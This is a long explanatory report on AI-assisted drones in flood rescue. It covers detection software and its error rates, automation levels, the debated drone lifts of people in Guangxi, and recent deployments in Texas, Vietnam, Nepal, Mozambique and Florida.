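# AI-assisted drones in flood rescue: testing, safety and reliability

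## What do drones do in a flood rescue, and where does AI come in?

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A remote pilot on the ground, software, or a combination of the two controls it. Emergency agencies have flown drones at floods since at least 2005, when crews used them after Hurricane Katrina to find out how high the Pearl River had crested, according to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) report *Use of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems for Emergency Management of Flooding* (2019). Most rescue drones are small battery-powered machines with several rotors and a camera. In 2019 a usable one cost about $1,000 and could fly for 20 to 25 minutes. Some much larger drones can lift a person, and some can circle for hours.

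In an AI-assisted drone, learned software does part of the image recognition, planning or flying. Programmers tune this software on a large set of example images until its answers mostly agree with human labels, rather than writing out rules for, say, what a person looks like from 50 metres up. Much of a drone's automation is not learned. For example, an autopilot that holds a set height uses ordinary control engineering.

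### The tasks of a rescue

Finding people usually comes first. The drone carries an ordinary camera, a thermal camera that picks up body heat, or both, and people on the ground watch the live video or go through still photographs afterwards. FHWA prefers high-resolution stills for searches because a paused video often lacks the detail a searcher needs. Some crews also talk to the people they are looking for. *Drones helped find people after Nepal floods*, by the Associated Press reporters Kafle and Hussain, describes a pilot who used loudspeakers mounted on his drone after the 2026 floods in Nepal.

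To reach someone spotted in a drone photograph, a ground team needs that person's position. But the photograph normally records where the drone was, which may be some way from the person if the camera was pointing sideways. Working out the person's position also requires the drone's height and the camera's angle, which crews often don't have.

The next task is to map the water and the damage, showing which roads are passable, which bridges are standing, and where the flood is heading. An expert can watch live video, on flights that typically last 8 to 12 minutes. Alternatively, the drone can photograph the area in parallel strips, and software can stitch the pictures into an orthomosaic, a single image corrected to line up with a map. Moving water spoils the stitching, so FHWA expected crews to rely on an expert's visual assessment during the flood.

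Machine-learning software has come closest to routine use in damage mapping. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reported the first known case of emergency managers using such software on drone images during a response, at Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. By May 2026 it was part of the standard procedure that 23 drone teams practised in an exercise across Florida and Missouri. In that exercise, the program labelled the buildings and roads on a map in 3.5 minutes on average, according to *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). Uploading the map to the office where the program ran took roughly an hour, even with the phone network intact. The building labels were good, but the program marked 35% of the road length as damaged when the true figure was about 5%. A trained person therefore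 still has to check the output before it reaches anyone who might act on it.

Restoring phone coverage takes a different kind of aircraft, a large fixed-wing drone that circles over the flood and acts as a phone mast. China Daily's *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026) describes a model that can cover about 50 square kilometres and was built for places where road, power and network have all failed. The order of tasks isn't fixed, and in the Guangxi floods of July 2026 Chinese responders put communications first.

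Drones can drop food, water, medicine or a flotation device for someone in the water, and their attraction is speed. An employee of a drone company at the Guangxi floods told the state news agency, in Xinhua's *Drones forge aerial lifeline for flood-hit villages in south China* (2026), that a boat needed two to three hours for a round trip to some villages, while a cargo drone could reach them in three to four minutes carrying about 100 kg. The employee's company has a commercial interest, and the comparison is between a round trip and a one-way flight, but the drone would still be much faster after a generous correction. A load on a line swings and makes the drone behave unpredictably, and FHWA warned that operators lose their sense of depth and come too close to people.

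Lifting people out is the rarest task and the most disputed. *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine* (Surman and Lockey, 2024) described evacuating casualties by drone as mostly theoretical, apart from reports of real cases in the war in Ukraine. Two years later, a heavy-lift drone pulled a trapped truck driver from floodwater in Guangxi. The drone maker DJI says nobody should use its machines this way, according to *Viral photos of heavy-duty drones rescuing China's flood victims spark debate* (Chen, 2026).

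### What a flood changes

Rescue services already use drones to look for lost hikers and skiers, but searching a flooded river is harder. People move with the water, so they may be far downstream of where they were last seen, and some may have climbed out. Those still in the water show only a head or an arm among waves and glare, while others lie under mud or tangled in debris. A thermal camera helps find survivors in open water, where FHWA thought it might be the most reliable tool, but leaves block the heat signal of anyone under trees. Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia reports that one of its researchers, Dr. Dharmawan, named murky water, debris, poor light and partly covered victims as conditions that weaken detection software.

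The flood also hampers the crew. Heavy rain grounds small drones. Water covers possible takeoff sites and cuts the roads a pilot would otherwise drive along to keep up with the search. Blocked roads create a demand for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the remote pilot cannot see the drone with the naked eye. These flights depend more heavily on radio than flights within sight, and most authorities control them much more strictly. Vertical Aviation International's *FAA proposes rules for drone BVLOS operations* (2025) covers an American proposal for general rules on BVLOS flights.

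A lost link occurs when the radio connection between pilot and drone breaks. The official US definition, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, adds that the aircraft will then carry out a predictable or planned manoeuvre. Commonly it flies back to its take-off point, and whether that is safe depends on what else is in the air.

There is often a lot of air traffic over a flood. Rescue helicopters frequently fly below 200 feet (about 60 metres), where drones also fly, and some follow a river at treetop level. In July 2025 a drone struck a National Guard helicopter over the Texas floods and forced it to land. The drone belonged to the state police and was part of the official search, although local officials first blamed a private hobbyist, according to *Drone Strikes Texas-Flood Rescue Helicopter*, an updated report on the aviation site AVweb. It had been flying an automated mapping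 route and had begun its automatic return home.

### Three jobs for software

The term "autonomous drone" is ambiguous because software can take over at least three jobs in a search: flying the aircraft, choosing where to search, and examining the images.

Flying the aircraft means holding height and speed, following a route on the map, and avoiding obstacles such as trees. Automating this is like cruise control in a car, where the driver decides where to go and the car keeps the speed.

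Software can also choose where a drone searches, much as a satellite navigation app picks a route around a traffic jam. The simplest plan is to cover the whole area in strips, which a program can draw in moments. More advanced software ranks places by how likely a person is to be there. A University of Dayton team described such a design in the World Economic Forum's *Could autonomous drones be the future of search and rescue missions?* (2021). Their software scans a wide scene, skips unpromising areas and examines the rest closely. In a flood, the promising places may be heaps of driftwood and rubbish, since the current tends to leave bodies and debris in the same spots.

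A detector is software that marks the places in an image where a person appears to be, much as a phone finds the faces in a photo album. The main reason to use one is speed, as Robin Murphy and Thomas Manzini, roboticists at Texas A&M University, explain in NDTV's *Why Drones, AI Still Struggle To Find Missing Flood Victims Quickly* (2025). A single 20-minute flight can produce more than 800 photographs, so ten flights produce more than 8,000. Image review (people looking through the photographs for signs of a missing person) would take over 22 hours at ten seconds a picture. Murphy and Manzini estimate that a proper look takes one to three minutes, which raises the total to at least 130 hours. Software needs less than a second per picture, which makes it far faster than people, but they did not think it was more accurate.

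A drone can be automated in one of these jobs and manual in the others. The police drone in Texas followed a programmed route, but that doesn't mean software was searching its pictures. In the Florida exercise, machine-learning software labelled the damage but did not steer the drone, and the pilots chose the flying height. Adeel Khalid of Kennesaw State University, writing in The Laconia Daily Sun in 2026, describes an experimental drone that combines two of the jobs by flying a search grid by itself while a detector looks for people in the images. The grid is a fixed pattern, though, and the rescue team at the ground station decides what to do about each detection.

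In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its approach on the view that designers automate specific tasks, not whole aircraft. It considers terms like "autonomous aircraft" too broad for setting requirements.

For any one task there is still the matter of how much the software does. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators, uses a scale from 0 to 5. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates it with the control of flight speed:

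| Level | Who does what | Flight speed as an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | The pilot does everything | The pilot works the throttle without a speed reading |
| 1, assisted | Software supplies information | Software shows the speed and its limits; the pilot adjusts the throttle |
| 2, task reduction | The pilot leads and software does part of the work | The pilot sets a speed; software works the throttle |
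| 3, supervised | Software leads and the pilot watches throughout | Software sets the speed while the pilot supervises |
| 4, managed by exception | Software works alone and alerts the pilot to trouble | Software sets the speed and raises an alert at a preset limit |
| 5, full automation | Software does the whole task | Nobody on the ground monitors the speed or steps in |

Each level applies only within stated operating conditions, which are the range of weather, height, terrain and light the designers built the system for. A drone that operates at level 4 over dry farmland in daylight might not reach that level over a flooded town at dusk.

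The hard step is from level 3 to level 4. At level 3 a person watches all the time and can catch a mistake as it happens, while at level 4 the pilot may be doing something else until the alert sounds. The FAA makes similar distinctions, based on whether the pilot must supervise the task and whether the pilot can take it over. It reserves the word "autonomous" for tasks that the pilot has no means of performing. Rescue researchers use the word more loosely, generally to mean that software chooses the route or reacts to events without a pilot's command at each step, though a pilot may well be standing by, ready to take over.

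### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector can go wrong by missing a person or by marking something that isn't one, and a single score tends to hide one of these errors. Suppose ten people are stranded in the area a drone photographs. The detector makes 20 marks, and 8 of them fall on different people. Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. It misses the other two. Precision is the share of the marks that fall on people, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The other 12 marks are false alarms, such as a log, a bin bag or a patch of light on the water.

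There is a trade-off between the two figures. Developers can set a detector to mark anything that looks even slightly like a person, which raises recall but produces many false alarms. Someone has to check each mark, and if the image is unclear, a ground team may have to wade through debris and mud to reach the spot. A stricter setting means fewer of these trips, but the detector misses more people.

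Precision also depends on how many people there are to find. If the 20 marks came from one flight of 800 images, the 12 false alarms amount to 1.5 per hundred images. If the same detector were used on ten such flights to look for one missing person, the same rate would produce 120 false alarms across 8,000 images and at most one correct mark. Precision would drop from 40% to below 1%, even though the software was no worse. This is why researchers often report false alarms per image, and why a precision figure from a trial with many volunteers in view is of little use for predicting precision in a search for a single person.

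Even a detector with excellent figures on both counts is one part of an aircraft that has to fly, often low, over people who can't get out of its way. Before deciding whether to rely on such a drone, a rescue service needs to know whether it finds people in a real flood, whether it is safe to fly above them, and whether it does better than a human crew that flies the drone and checks the pictures itself.

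## What have drones done in recent floods?

Between August 2024 and August 2026, crews flew drones after floods and hurricanes in the United States, China, Vietnam, Mozambique and Nepal. In almost all of these deployments, pilots controlled the flights and people watched the video. Some records of the deployments include official counts, more rely on what operators told reporters about their own work, and a few consist of little more than a short press video.

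### Guangxi, July 2026

The largest of these deployments followed Typhoon Maysak, which brought days of extreme rain to Guangxi in southern China. On the morning of 6 July, water topped the Liulan reservoir in Hengzhou and broke through part of it. People climbed onto vehicle roofs and floating debris. Liang Weilei, who sells DJI farm drones and is vice-president of Hengzhou's drone association, asked his customers to bring any machine that could carry a load. His interview in Beijing Daily's *洪灾中无人机如何“吊人”施救* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the pilots did.

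The Ministry of Emergency Management sent two Wing Loong drones, which are large fixed-wing aircraft, to restore phone coverage. Xinhua reported that they provided service more than 8,000 times, while China Daily put the number of users at more than 180. Both figures can be right if each phone connected many times, but the smaller one better indicates how many people the drones helped. The flood stranded more than 15,000 residents in Yunbiao, the worst-hit town, according to a report by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN quoted in Human Progress' *tech powered rescues save lives as floods hit south china*.

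Most flights delivered supplies. Ramunion, a volunteer rescue team from Hangzhou, told Xinhua that its drones made 35 flights in four hours and took 4 tonnes of food, water and medicine to three villages, or about 114 kg a flight. The total for the whole flood is less certain. *大疆无人机打破“严禁载人”底线规则 洪灾现场吊运群众脱险* (Yu and Yun, 2026) quotes DJI as saying that drones had delivered over 1,000 tonnes by 8 July and that nearly 100 were at work. Yangcheng Evening News' *无人机洪灾中吊人救命，为啥平时不能？* (2026) gives "several hundred tonnes" for the same date. At 100 kg a flight, DJI's figure would mean 10,000 flights in three days, or about 100 for each drone. That is conceivable when a crossing takes a few minutes, but nobody has published a flight log to check it against.

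Chen reported that drones also surveyed the flooded areas and located people who were still trapped, but did not say how many. Liang's description suggests that many of these searches started with a phone call or message. Residents or a village committee reported that someone needed help, and the pilot used the drone's live video to find the exact spot.

Liang knew of three to five cases in Hengzhou in which a drone lifted someone. Most happened at the start of the flood, in places that boats had not yet reached. In the best-known case, a tanker driver was stuck on top of his truck in fast water. A pilot reported this to the rescue command and, with its agreement, flew a firefighter to the tanker on a line below the drone. The firefighter strapped the driver in, and the drone carried the driver to safe ground, then went back for the firefighter. Liang said such a rescue usually took no more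 than 20 minutes from the first sighting, with the stranded person in the air for under a minute. The tanker rescue seems to count as one case even though the drone carried somebody three times, so there were probably more than five flights with a person on the line.

Other reports are consistent with Liang's count. Yu and Yun describe two people lifted on 6 July, the tanker driver and a chronically ill villager in Wangzhuang. The CGTN report describes a team that drove over 1,700 km to Yunbiao, hoisted two residents off a roof and took them away by inflatable boat. The villager was also evacuated by drone and boat, so the two accounts may overlap, and together they cover three or four people.

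The aircraft were DJI farm drones (the T100 and T100S) and cargo drones (the FC100 and FC200), which can carry close to 100 kg. Liang had heard of a few malfunctions, which he did not describe, but no accidents. He considered communications the worst problem. The flood had knocked out many phone masts, and without a signal the drones could not fix their position precisely, possibly because many farm drones refine their satellite position with corrections sent over the phone network. Pilots also risked losing contact with the aircraft on long flights, so they set up DJI relay stations to extend the link.

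Many people first learned of the lifts from an AI-generated picture of a drone carrying a rescuer and a resident at the same time. Liang said that lifting two people was possible in principle, but that nobody in Hengzhou had tried it because of the risk that a passenger who was heavy or moved about would disturb the flight. Two average adults would also weigh more than the payload he gave for these machines. Xinhua's *Drone deployed in flood rescue in south China's Guangxi* (2026) has real footage of the truck driver crossing the water, and People's Daily's *Drone flood rescue* (2026) has real footage of people in the air over Hengzhou, but neither gives a count.

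The drones were a small part of the response. Local authorities counted more than 8,300 rescuers and 5,700 boats.

### Should a cargo drone lift a person?

China's safety rules for civil drones bar them in principle from carrying people, according to i-Media's *廣西洪災無人機違規載人救命* (2026), a report from Taiwan. DJI also says that nobody should use its drones for this. Yangcheng Evening News sets out the safety reasons. A typical farm drone can lift 95 kg, more than an average man weighs, but one stopped motor can put the passenger in danger. An aircraft certified to carry people has to stay safe after any single part fails. The farm drone's frame, designed for sacks of fertiliser, also has no anchor points for a harness and nothing to cushion a fall.

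The authorities do enforce the rule in ordinary circumstances. In December 2025 a pilot in Fengjie, Chongqing, used a farm drone to carry people up a mountain, more than 10 metres above the ground. He lost his operator's certificate the following March, and the police also penalised him. According to Yangcheng Evening News, no flood pilot was known to have received such a penalty.

The argument for breaking the rule in Guangxi was that the people might have drowned before any other help arrived. One pilot said he knew that the flight broke the normal rules, but that waiting could have used up the time needed to save someone. The state-run news site Guangming defended the lifts with an argument already popular online, that drones may not lift people in principle, but people matter more than the principle. Yu and Yun add that the lifts were not reckless, because the crews worked under the rescue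 command, calculated the load, reinforced the slings and chose short, low routes clear of wires and trees.

An earlier rescue in Guangxi had prompted a similar argument. During the 2025 floods, Lai Zhongxin was moving villagers' belongings with his farm drone when he saw a man on a roof and used the drone to lift him to a road. In The New York Times' *Video shows drone rescuing stranded man during flood in China* (2025), the aviation consultant Louis Liu compared this to lifting someone out of a fire with an excavator because nothing better was at hand. He thought the law would overlook such a rescue if the person was about to drown.

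Liu's comparison is sound but incomplete. For someone on a roof in rising water, a drone that would fail every test for passenger flight may still be safer than staying put. But this depends on whether the person is about to be swept away and whether a boat will arrive in time, both of which the pilot has to judge quickly. It also depends on how often such lifts go wrong, which nobody knows. If one lift in ten ended in an accident, five in a row would still go well 59% of the time, so the clean record in Hengzhou is weak evidence of safety.

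Caixin's *无人机参与广西水灾救援 紧急时刻可吊人* (2026) reported that, in practice, a pilot could move someone by drone if that person might be washed away at any moment and the on-site rescue command approved. i-Media, however, found no clause in the regulations that expressly authorises such flights in a disaster, so pilots relied on a commander's approval and on the authorities' leniency afterwards. Guangming said that it was not encouraging people to break the rule, and called for a proper legal basis. Other commentators proposed an exception for major disasters, run jointly by the emergency, aviation and air traffic authorities, with requirements for pilots' qualifications, equipment checks and the rigging of the load.

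That proposal would improve a practice that is likely to continue. Days after the Hengzhou lifts, rescuers in Tieling, in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, failed several times to launch a boat and then used a drone to take an elderly person from a house in water more than 1.5 metres deep. Wang (2026), in *连续暴雨致河水漫灌 无人机“神兵天降”硬核救援被困老人*, acknowledged the ban and defended the flight with the same argument used for the Guangxi flights. China also had more than 3.28 million registered drones in 2025, according to Sanlihe's *无人机“破例”吊人彰显民生温度* (2026), a commentary in which the aviation specialist Li Hanming describes the country's commercial drones as a potential emergency reserve. Many of their pilots spray crops for a living, and few are likely to have practised lifting a person.

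DJI's conduct shows how hard it is to hold a firm position on the lifts. It opposed them, but from 8 July it offered free repairs for farm and cargo drones damaged in the Guangxi rescue work. The offer covered the whole relief effort, and a narrower one would have been difficult to administer.

### Searches in Texas and Vietnam

The flood of 4 July 2025 in the Texas Hill Country killed 133 people, including at least 27 campers and counsellors from Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp. Heal-Corp, a non-profit disaster group, arrived the same day but could not launch its rescue boat because the Guadalupe River was too high. Magill (2025) reported in *Drones Join the Front Lines in Deadly Texas Flood Response* that the group's volunteers instead flew two DJI drones with ordinary and thermal cameras. They searched in grids 500 feet (about 150 metres) wide and found no survivors.

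The team then turned to searching for the dead, and for about two weeks it covered some 40 miles (64 km) of valley from Camp Mystic to the town of Comfort. The drones could follow a programmed grid and hover over one spot for 35 to 40 minutes. Up to eight people could watch the video in a command trailer, and the crew directed volunteers and cadaver dogs to places in the debris worth checking. Drones and ground teams together found the bodies of several people. Larry Mynar, Heal-Corp's president, did not say how much of this was due to the drones rather than the dogs and searchers, and it may not be possible to tell.

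Mynar praised the camera, which let him read the writing on a Coke bottle from 200 feet up. That is a fair measure of picture quality, but a bottle in plain sight is much easier to find than a body under a pile of driftwood. Finding no survivors doesn't show that the search was poor, since there may have been nobody alive in the area by the time the drones took off. The pilots landed when a helicopter appeared on their receiver, which was sensible given the reported collision between a drone and a helicopter elsewhere in the search.

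Software had a limited role here. The grid was a fixed pattern, and a program called DroneSense shared the video so that several people could look at once. Magill doesn't mention any detection software.

A drone search found people alive in Vietnam after floods cut off much of Khánh Hòa province in November 2025. A friend had asked Lương Việt Quốc, chief executive of the drone company Real-time Robotics, to look for relatives who had been out of contact for days. His staff drove there from Ho Chi Minh City with three of the company's Hera drones, food, life jackets and phones. On 22 November, one drone found a kindergarten surrounded by water, with seven children, ten adults and an elderly woman inside. The team dropped supplies to sustain them until ground crews could arrive, according to Viet Nam News.

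This is the clearest recent example of a drone search that located people in need, though the account comes from the company that built the aircraft. It is also unclear why the team searched there. Families had been sending the team messages about relatives, including children stranded in schools, so one of the messages may have named the place. Quốc concluded that finding people matters more than carrying heavier loads, and that many small drones kept in flood-prone areas before it rains would do better than a few large ones sent from a distant city.

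After the flood, Real-time Robotics was still developing AI to pick out children, old people and anyone showing signs of medical distress, so that rescuers could go to them first. Viet Nam News describes drones scanning for movement and improvised distress signals, but doesn't say that software spotted the kindergarten.

### National teams in Nepal and Mozambique

Nepal's flood of August 2026 showed that the two or three drones a volunteer group can fly are far too few when a disaster cuts off whole valleys. A glacier collapse sent mud and water down the Bhote Koshi and Trishuli rivers, destroying more than 35 bridges. By 29 August, at least 669 people had died in Nepal and about 2,426 were missing, according to DroneXL's *Nepal Asks Abroad For Cargo Drones As China Flies 47 Next Door* (2026).

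That day about a dozen drone operators, soldiers and police officers met at Devighat to test whether a cargo drone could supply the far bank of the Trishuli. The drone could carry 100 kg, and on its first flight it took 59 kg of rice, noodles, clothing and sanitary pads. It flew low across the river, hovered while people unloaded it, and was back in about three minutes. Some of the pilots had already flown loads high in the Himalayas, so inexperience had not caused the delay. The group repeated the test several times and planned to show the results to the authorities, who had not yet decided whether to include drone deliveries in the official relief effort.

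A video posted by an Indian television reporter showed the Armed Police Force already flying food, water and medicine to stranded residents in the same area. Nepal's police had announced four drones for the search. The foreign minister asked other governments for heavy-lift machines, saying that steep gorges and unpredictable weather limited where large helicopters could go. Across the border in Tibet, China's fire service had 47 drones at the scene within about a day and a half. That number shows the size of the effort, but not how many people the drones found or supplied.

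The African Development Bank used $967,000 from a Korean trust fund to help Mozambique's government buy drones and train pilots for flood work. The equipment consists of two fixed-wing drones for mapping and search, small robotic boats that measure water depth and quality, and a portable control station. When floods destroyed 30,000 homes in the south in February 2026, the trained pilots launched drones within hours. They mapped the flood and monitored water levels for the national authorities (El Khili, 2026, *Drone pilots take on Mozambique's disasters*).

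El Khili, who works for the bank, writes that "the drones found the people" but gives no number, place or date. This is his strongest claim and the least supported. He also credits the project with 30 certified pilots and ten instructors, but the training ran from October 2025 to April 2026, so some of them were presumably still learning when the flood came. The mapping flights are easier to accept because mapping is the ordinary use of such aircraft. If the programme keeps its pilots, its main benefit may be a faster first flight, since Nepal lost several days before its first flight.

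### Grading damage after hurricanes

CLARKE, which grades damage to buildings, has the longest operational history of any machine-learning software in this field. Researchers at Texas A&M University developed it and trained it on drone images of about 21,000 buildings from ten disasters, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*. The program lays existing building outlines over an orthomosaic, a stitched map of the area, and grades each building on a scale from no damage to destroyed.

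*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) reports that in Florida in 2024, an AI system graded damage to 222 buildings from one drone flight after Hurricane Debby and 193 from two flights after Hurricane Helene. The researchers withheld some of these grades. At Dekle Beach, the connection was so weak that the field team sent a lower-resolution map, on which each pixel covered about 25 cm of ground, and the researchers judged the resulting grades invalid. When they later ran the system on the full-resolution map, 82.6% of the buildings got a different grade, Manzini and colleagues reported.

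The building outlines also did not line up with the photographs, so the program sometimes graded the ground beside a house. Correcting the outlines by hand changed 39.1% of the grades at Dekle Beach. These percentages measure how often two runs of the program disagreed. They are not error rates, because Manzini and colleagues studied how the deployment went and did not check the grades for accuracy.

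The drones and software were supposed to save time, but in 2024 the pictures took about a day to reach the building-damage team, because phone and satellite links were poor and other rescue work had priority on them. The software itself was fast. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that a related program that marks damaged roads processed about 3 square miles (8 square kilometres) in five minutes on a desktop computer that a crew could take into the field. In exercises, Florida emergency managers had told the researchers that they could work with 50% accuracy if the results came within a day. The 2024 delay used up about the whole day before anyone had started to act on the results.

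The managers' tolerance of errors carries a risk. When they used the road maps, they went straight to the places that the program had marked as damaged and largely ignored the roads it had marked as clear. They could quickly check a false alarm, but they might never check a washed-out road that the program had missed.

The same building model also graded damage from river flooding caused by the remnants of Debby in Pennsylvania, using images from a crewed aeroplane rather than a drone. That flooding is closer to the kind of disaster this report covers.

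### Where did AI make a documented difference?

The table lists the cases roughly from best documented to worst. The first is also an operator's account, but it is far easier to check than an interview because the researchers published dates, flights and failures.

| Deployment | Best evidence | What it establishes | Learned software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2024 | Researchers' published record | Three flights, 415 buildings graded, some grades withheld | Graded the damage |
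| Guangxi phone coverage, 2026 | Figures in state media | More than 180 users connected | None reported |
| Nepal, 2026 | Police statement; press account of a test | Four search drones sent; 59 kg carried across a river | None reported |
| Guangxi lifts, 2026 | Operator's account, with press video | Three to five cases, no known accidents | None reported |
| Vietnam, 2025 | Operator's account | 18 people located | None reported in the search |
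| Texas, 2025 | Operator's account | No survivors found; several bodies found with ground teams | None reported |
| Mozambique, 2026 | Funder's account | Mapping flights; no count of people found | None reported |
| Tieling, 2026 | Press video | One person lifted | None reported |

Official figures mostly measure effort, such as the number of aircraft sent or phones connected. Reports that a drone found or saved people nearly always come from the operator. Operators have more reason to publicise a rescue than a search that found nobody. Heal-Corp was unusually frank about its first search in Texas, which makes the rest of its account more believable.

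Florida is the only one of these cases in which machine-learning software reportedly did part of the work. Some of the other drones may have used it without a reporter noticing, since many commercial models have automatic tracking or obstacle avoidance. No account describes software spotting a person that people watching the video had missed. In Florida, the software saved someone from grading several hundred buildings by eye, and emergency managers used the results. Nobody recorded whether a crew reached a damaged street sooner because of it.

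## How does AI find people in drone images, and how often does it miss them?

A photograph taken from 100 metres up can cover the area of two football pitches, and a person in it may be fewer than 20 pixels wide. Detection software processes the photograph in several steps and can miss a person at any of them.

### From photograph to mark

How large a person appears depends on the camera and the flying height. One common type of drone camera has a sensor 13.2 mm wide, a lens with a focal length of 8.8 mm, and pictures 5,472 pixels across. The ratio of sensor width to focal length is also the ratio of the ground in view to the drone's height, so from 100 m:

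- ground in view: 100 m × 13.2 ÷ 8.8 = 150 m
- ground per pixel: 150 m ÷ 5,472 ≈ 2.7 cm

A head and shoulders 50 cm wide therefore span about 18 pixels. If only the head is above water, its 20 cm width spans about 7 pixels. *ACG-Net* reports a similar resolution of 2 to 3 cm per pixel at about 100 m, for a forest survey with a one-inch, 20-megapixel drone camera. Flying at 50 m would double a person's width in pixels, but each photograph would cover only a quarter as much ground.

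Murphy and Manzini (2023), in *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, advise crews to point the camera straight down and overlap neighbouring photographs by 60%, so that every spot appears in at least two. They also prefer midday flights, because shadows obscure colour and shape. A wide-area survey produces 1,000 to 50,000 images.

Many detectors work on small images, often 640 pixels across. Shrinking the whole photograph to that size would reduce the 18-pixel person to about 2 pixels, so the software cuts the picture into tiles and examines each one at full resolution. The tiles overlap so that a person cut off at the edge of one tile appears whole in the next. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), for example, used tiles 1,024 pixels wide with a 256-pixel overlap, which makes 20 tiles from a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph.

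Splitting each frame into tiles can greatly improve detection at one height and worsen it at another. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, used video of a person walking along a trail, filmed from 117 m. When they shrank each frame to 640 pixels, the walker was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring marks in 1.8% of frames. With 24 full-resolution tiles, the figure was 92%, but this took 24 times as much computation. At a height of 9 m, the figure was 69% with shrunken frames but only 4% with tiles, probably because tiling made the walker look far bigger than the people in the training pictures.

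For each tile, the detector proposes boxes that might contain a person and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. A threshold then determines which boxes become marks. In *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection*, Pyrrö, Naseri and Jung (2021) tested the effect of this threshold on HERIDAL, a widely used collection of 1,647 drone photographs of people in wild country in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. At first their detector found 89.0% of the people with a precision of 17.7%, or more than four false alarms for each correct mark. A stricter threshold raised precision to 90.1% and lowered recall, the share of people found, by only 2.9 points. This is a best case because they compared thresholds on the same photographs they used for the final test, whereas a rescue team has to choose its threshold before it has seen the area.

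The detector can draw several boxes around one person, particularly where tiles overlap. The usual method keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it. Pyrrö and colleagues instead drew one large box around each overlapping group, since a rescue team can count the people on arrival. They also counted a box as correct if it placed the person within a square of about 20 m, which a ground team could search. Recall was 92.9% under these rules, compared with 86.1% under the usual deletion method and a strict rule for how closely a box must fit the person. Both figures came from the same detector and photographs, so a recall figure means little without the rule for what counted as a hit.

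The software next converts the mark into a position. If the camera pointed straight down, the drone's recorded position matches the centre of the picture, and a mark 1,000 pixels from the centre is about 27 m from that position on level ground. Finally, a person checks the mark, ideally against a second photograph of the same spot, before a ground team sets out. People are slow at this and make mistakes, but they can reject many of the marks that are obviously rocks or branches.

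### Colour, shape and heat

The simplest detection software looks for odd colours. *Evaluation of Color Anomaly Detection in Multispectral Images For Synthetic Aperture Sensing* describes the aim as finding pixels that would be improbable in the background landscape, and the 2022 paper includes the most common method, the Reed-Xiaoli or RX detector. RX calculates how far a pixel's colour lies from the average colour of the background, allowing for how much the background varies:

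D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the pixel's colour, written as a list of numbers such as its red, green and blue values. The average background colour is μ, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how the background's colour values vary together. In a green forest, a red jacket gives a much larger D than another shade of green does. The software marks pixels where D exceeds a cut-off.

RX needs no training pictures, which is useful when nobody has photographs of similar victims. But almost every picture contains some unusual pixels, and flood debris such as plastic, clothing and broken furniture adds many more. Mud also covers the bright jackets that the method relies on. Rescuers tried RX after the 2015 floods on the Blanco River in Texas and did not find the missing people, who had presumably been carried one to three miles downstream. Venkat and Anjali cite a more recent test on pictures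 taken about 300 m above forest during a police search. Colour-anomaly methods had a precision below 3.5% in that test, or more than 27 false marks for each correct one.

A trained detector uses shape and texture as well as colour, so it can find someone in dull clothes if its training pictures included enough people who looked similar. In a flood, water may hide everything below the neck, mud can reduce the contrast between a person and the bank, and branches break up the outline of a body. A detector trained on clean, fully visible people then has few of the features it learned to recognise.

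Thermal cameras avoid the problem of clothing colour, but their pictures are much coarser. Drones typically carry thermal cameras with 640 by 512 pixels (Büttner, Führer and colleagues, 2026, *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions*). If one of these covered the same 150 m strip as the colour camera above, each pixel would span 23 cm, and a person's head and shoulders would span about 2 pixels. Narrowing the view or flying lower gives more detail but slows the search. In the paper's pictures, which came from rescue operations and joint exercises, the average person took up 2% of the height, or about 10 pixels.

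Rock and soil can reach body temperature on a hot day, so Murphy and Manzini consider thermal imaging most useful in the morning and evening. Animals also show up as warm spots. Water blocks thermal radiation, so only the parts of a body above the surface are visible, and wet mud and debris can cover those parts too. Crews rarely use thermal cameras once they presume the missing person is dead, because the body soon loses its heat.

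### What happens when the water turns brown?

Vinaykumar and Kamasani tried to measure the effect of bad conditions by altering ordinary search photographs from HERIDAL and from SARD, a collection of drone video frames in which actors play lost or injured people. They trained three detectors of different designs on the clear pictures and fixed each detector's threshold. They then applied filters that imitate glare, muddy water, standing water, darkness and other conditions at three strengths. Fixing the threshold matters because a crew in the air can't retune its detector for each change in the weather.

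The table gives the range of recall across the three detectors at the strongest setting of each filter.

| Condition | Recall on HERIDAL | Recall on SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Standing water | 33–47% | 46–50% |
| Muddy water | 2–16% | 7–19% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

Glare reduced recall less than mud did, but it increased false alarms. One detector produced 33 false alarms on the 862 clear SARD test pictures and 655 on the same pictures with strong glare, an increase from 0.04 to 0.76 per picture.

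Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated the floods with filters that put a layer of mud colour or semi-transparent water over photographs of dry land, and they did not match the filters' strength to any real incident. The weaker settings reduced recall much less. Averaged over all three flood filters and three strengths, the detectors lost 23% to 30% of their clear-weather recall, which was less than they lost in simulated smoke or dust. But the filters left people in their original positions, with no driftwood on top of them, and the tests never combined conditions such as muddy water and dusk, which together could well reduce recall more than either alone.

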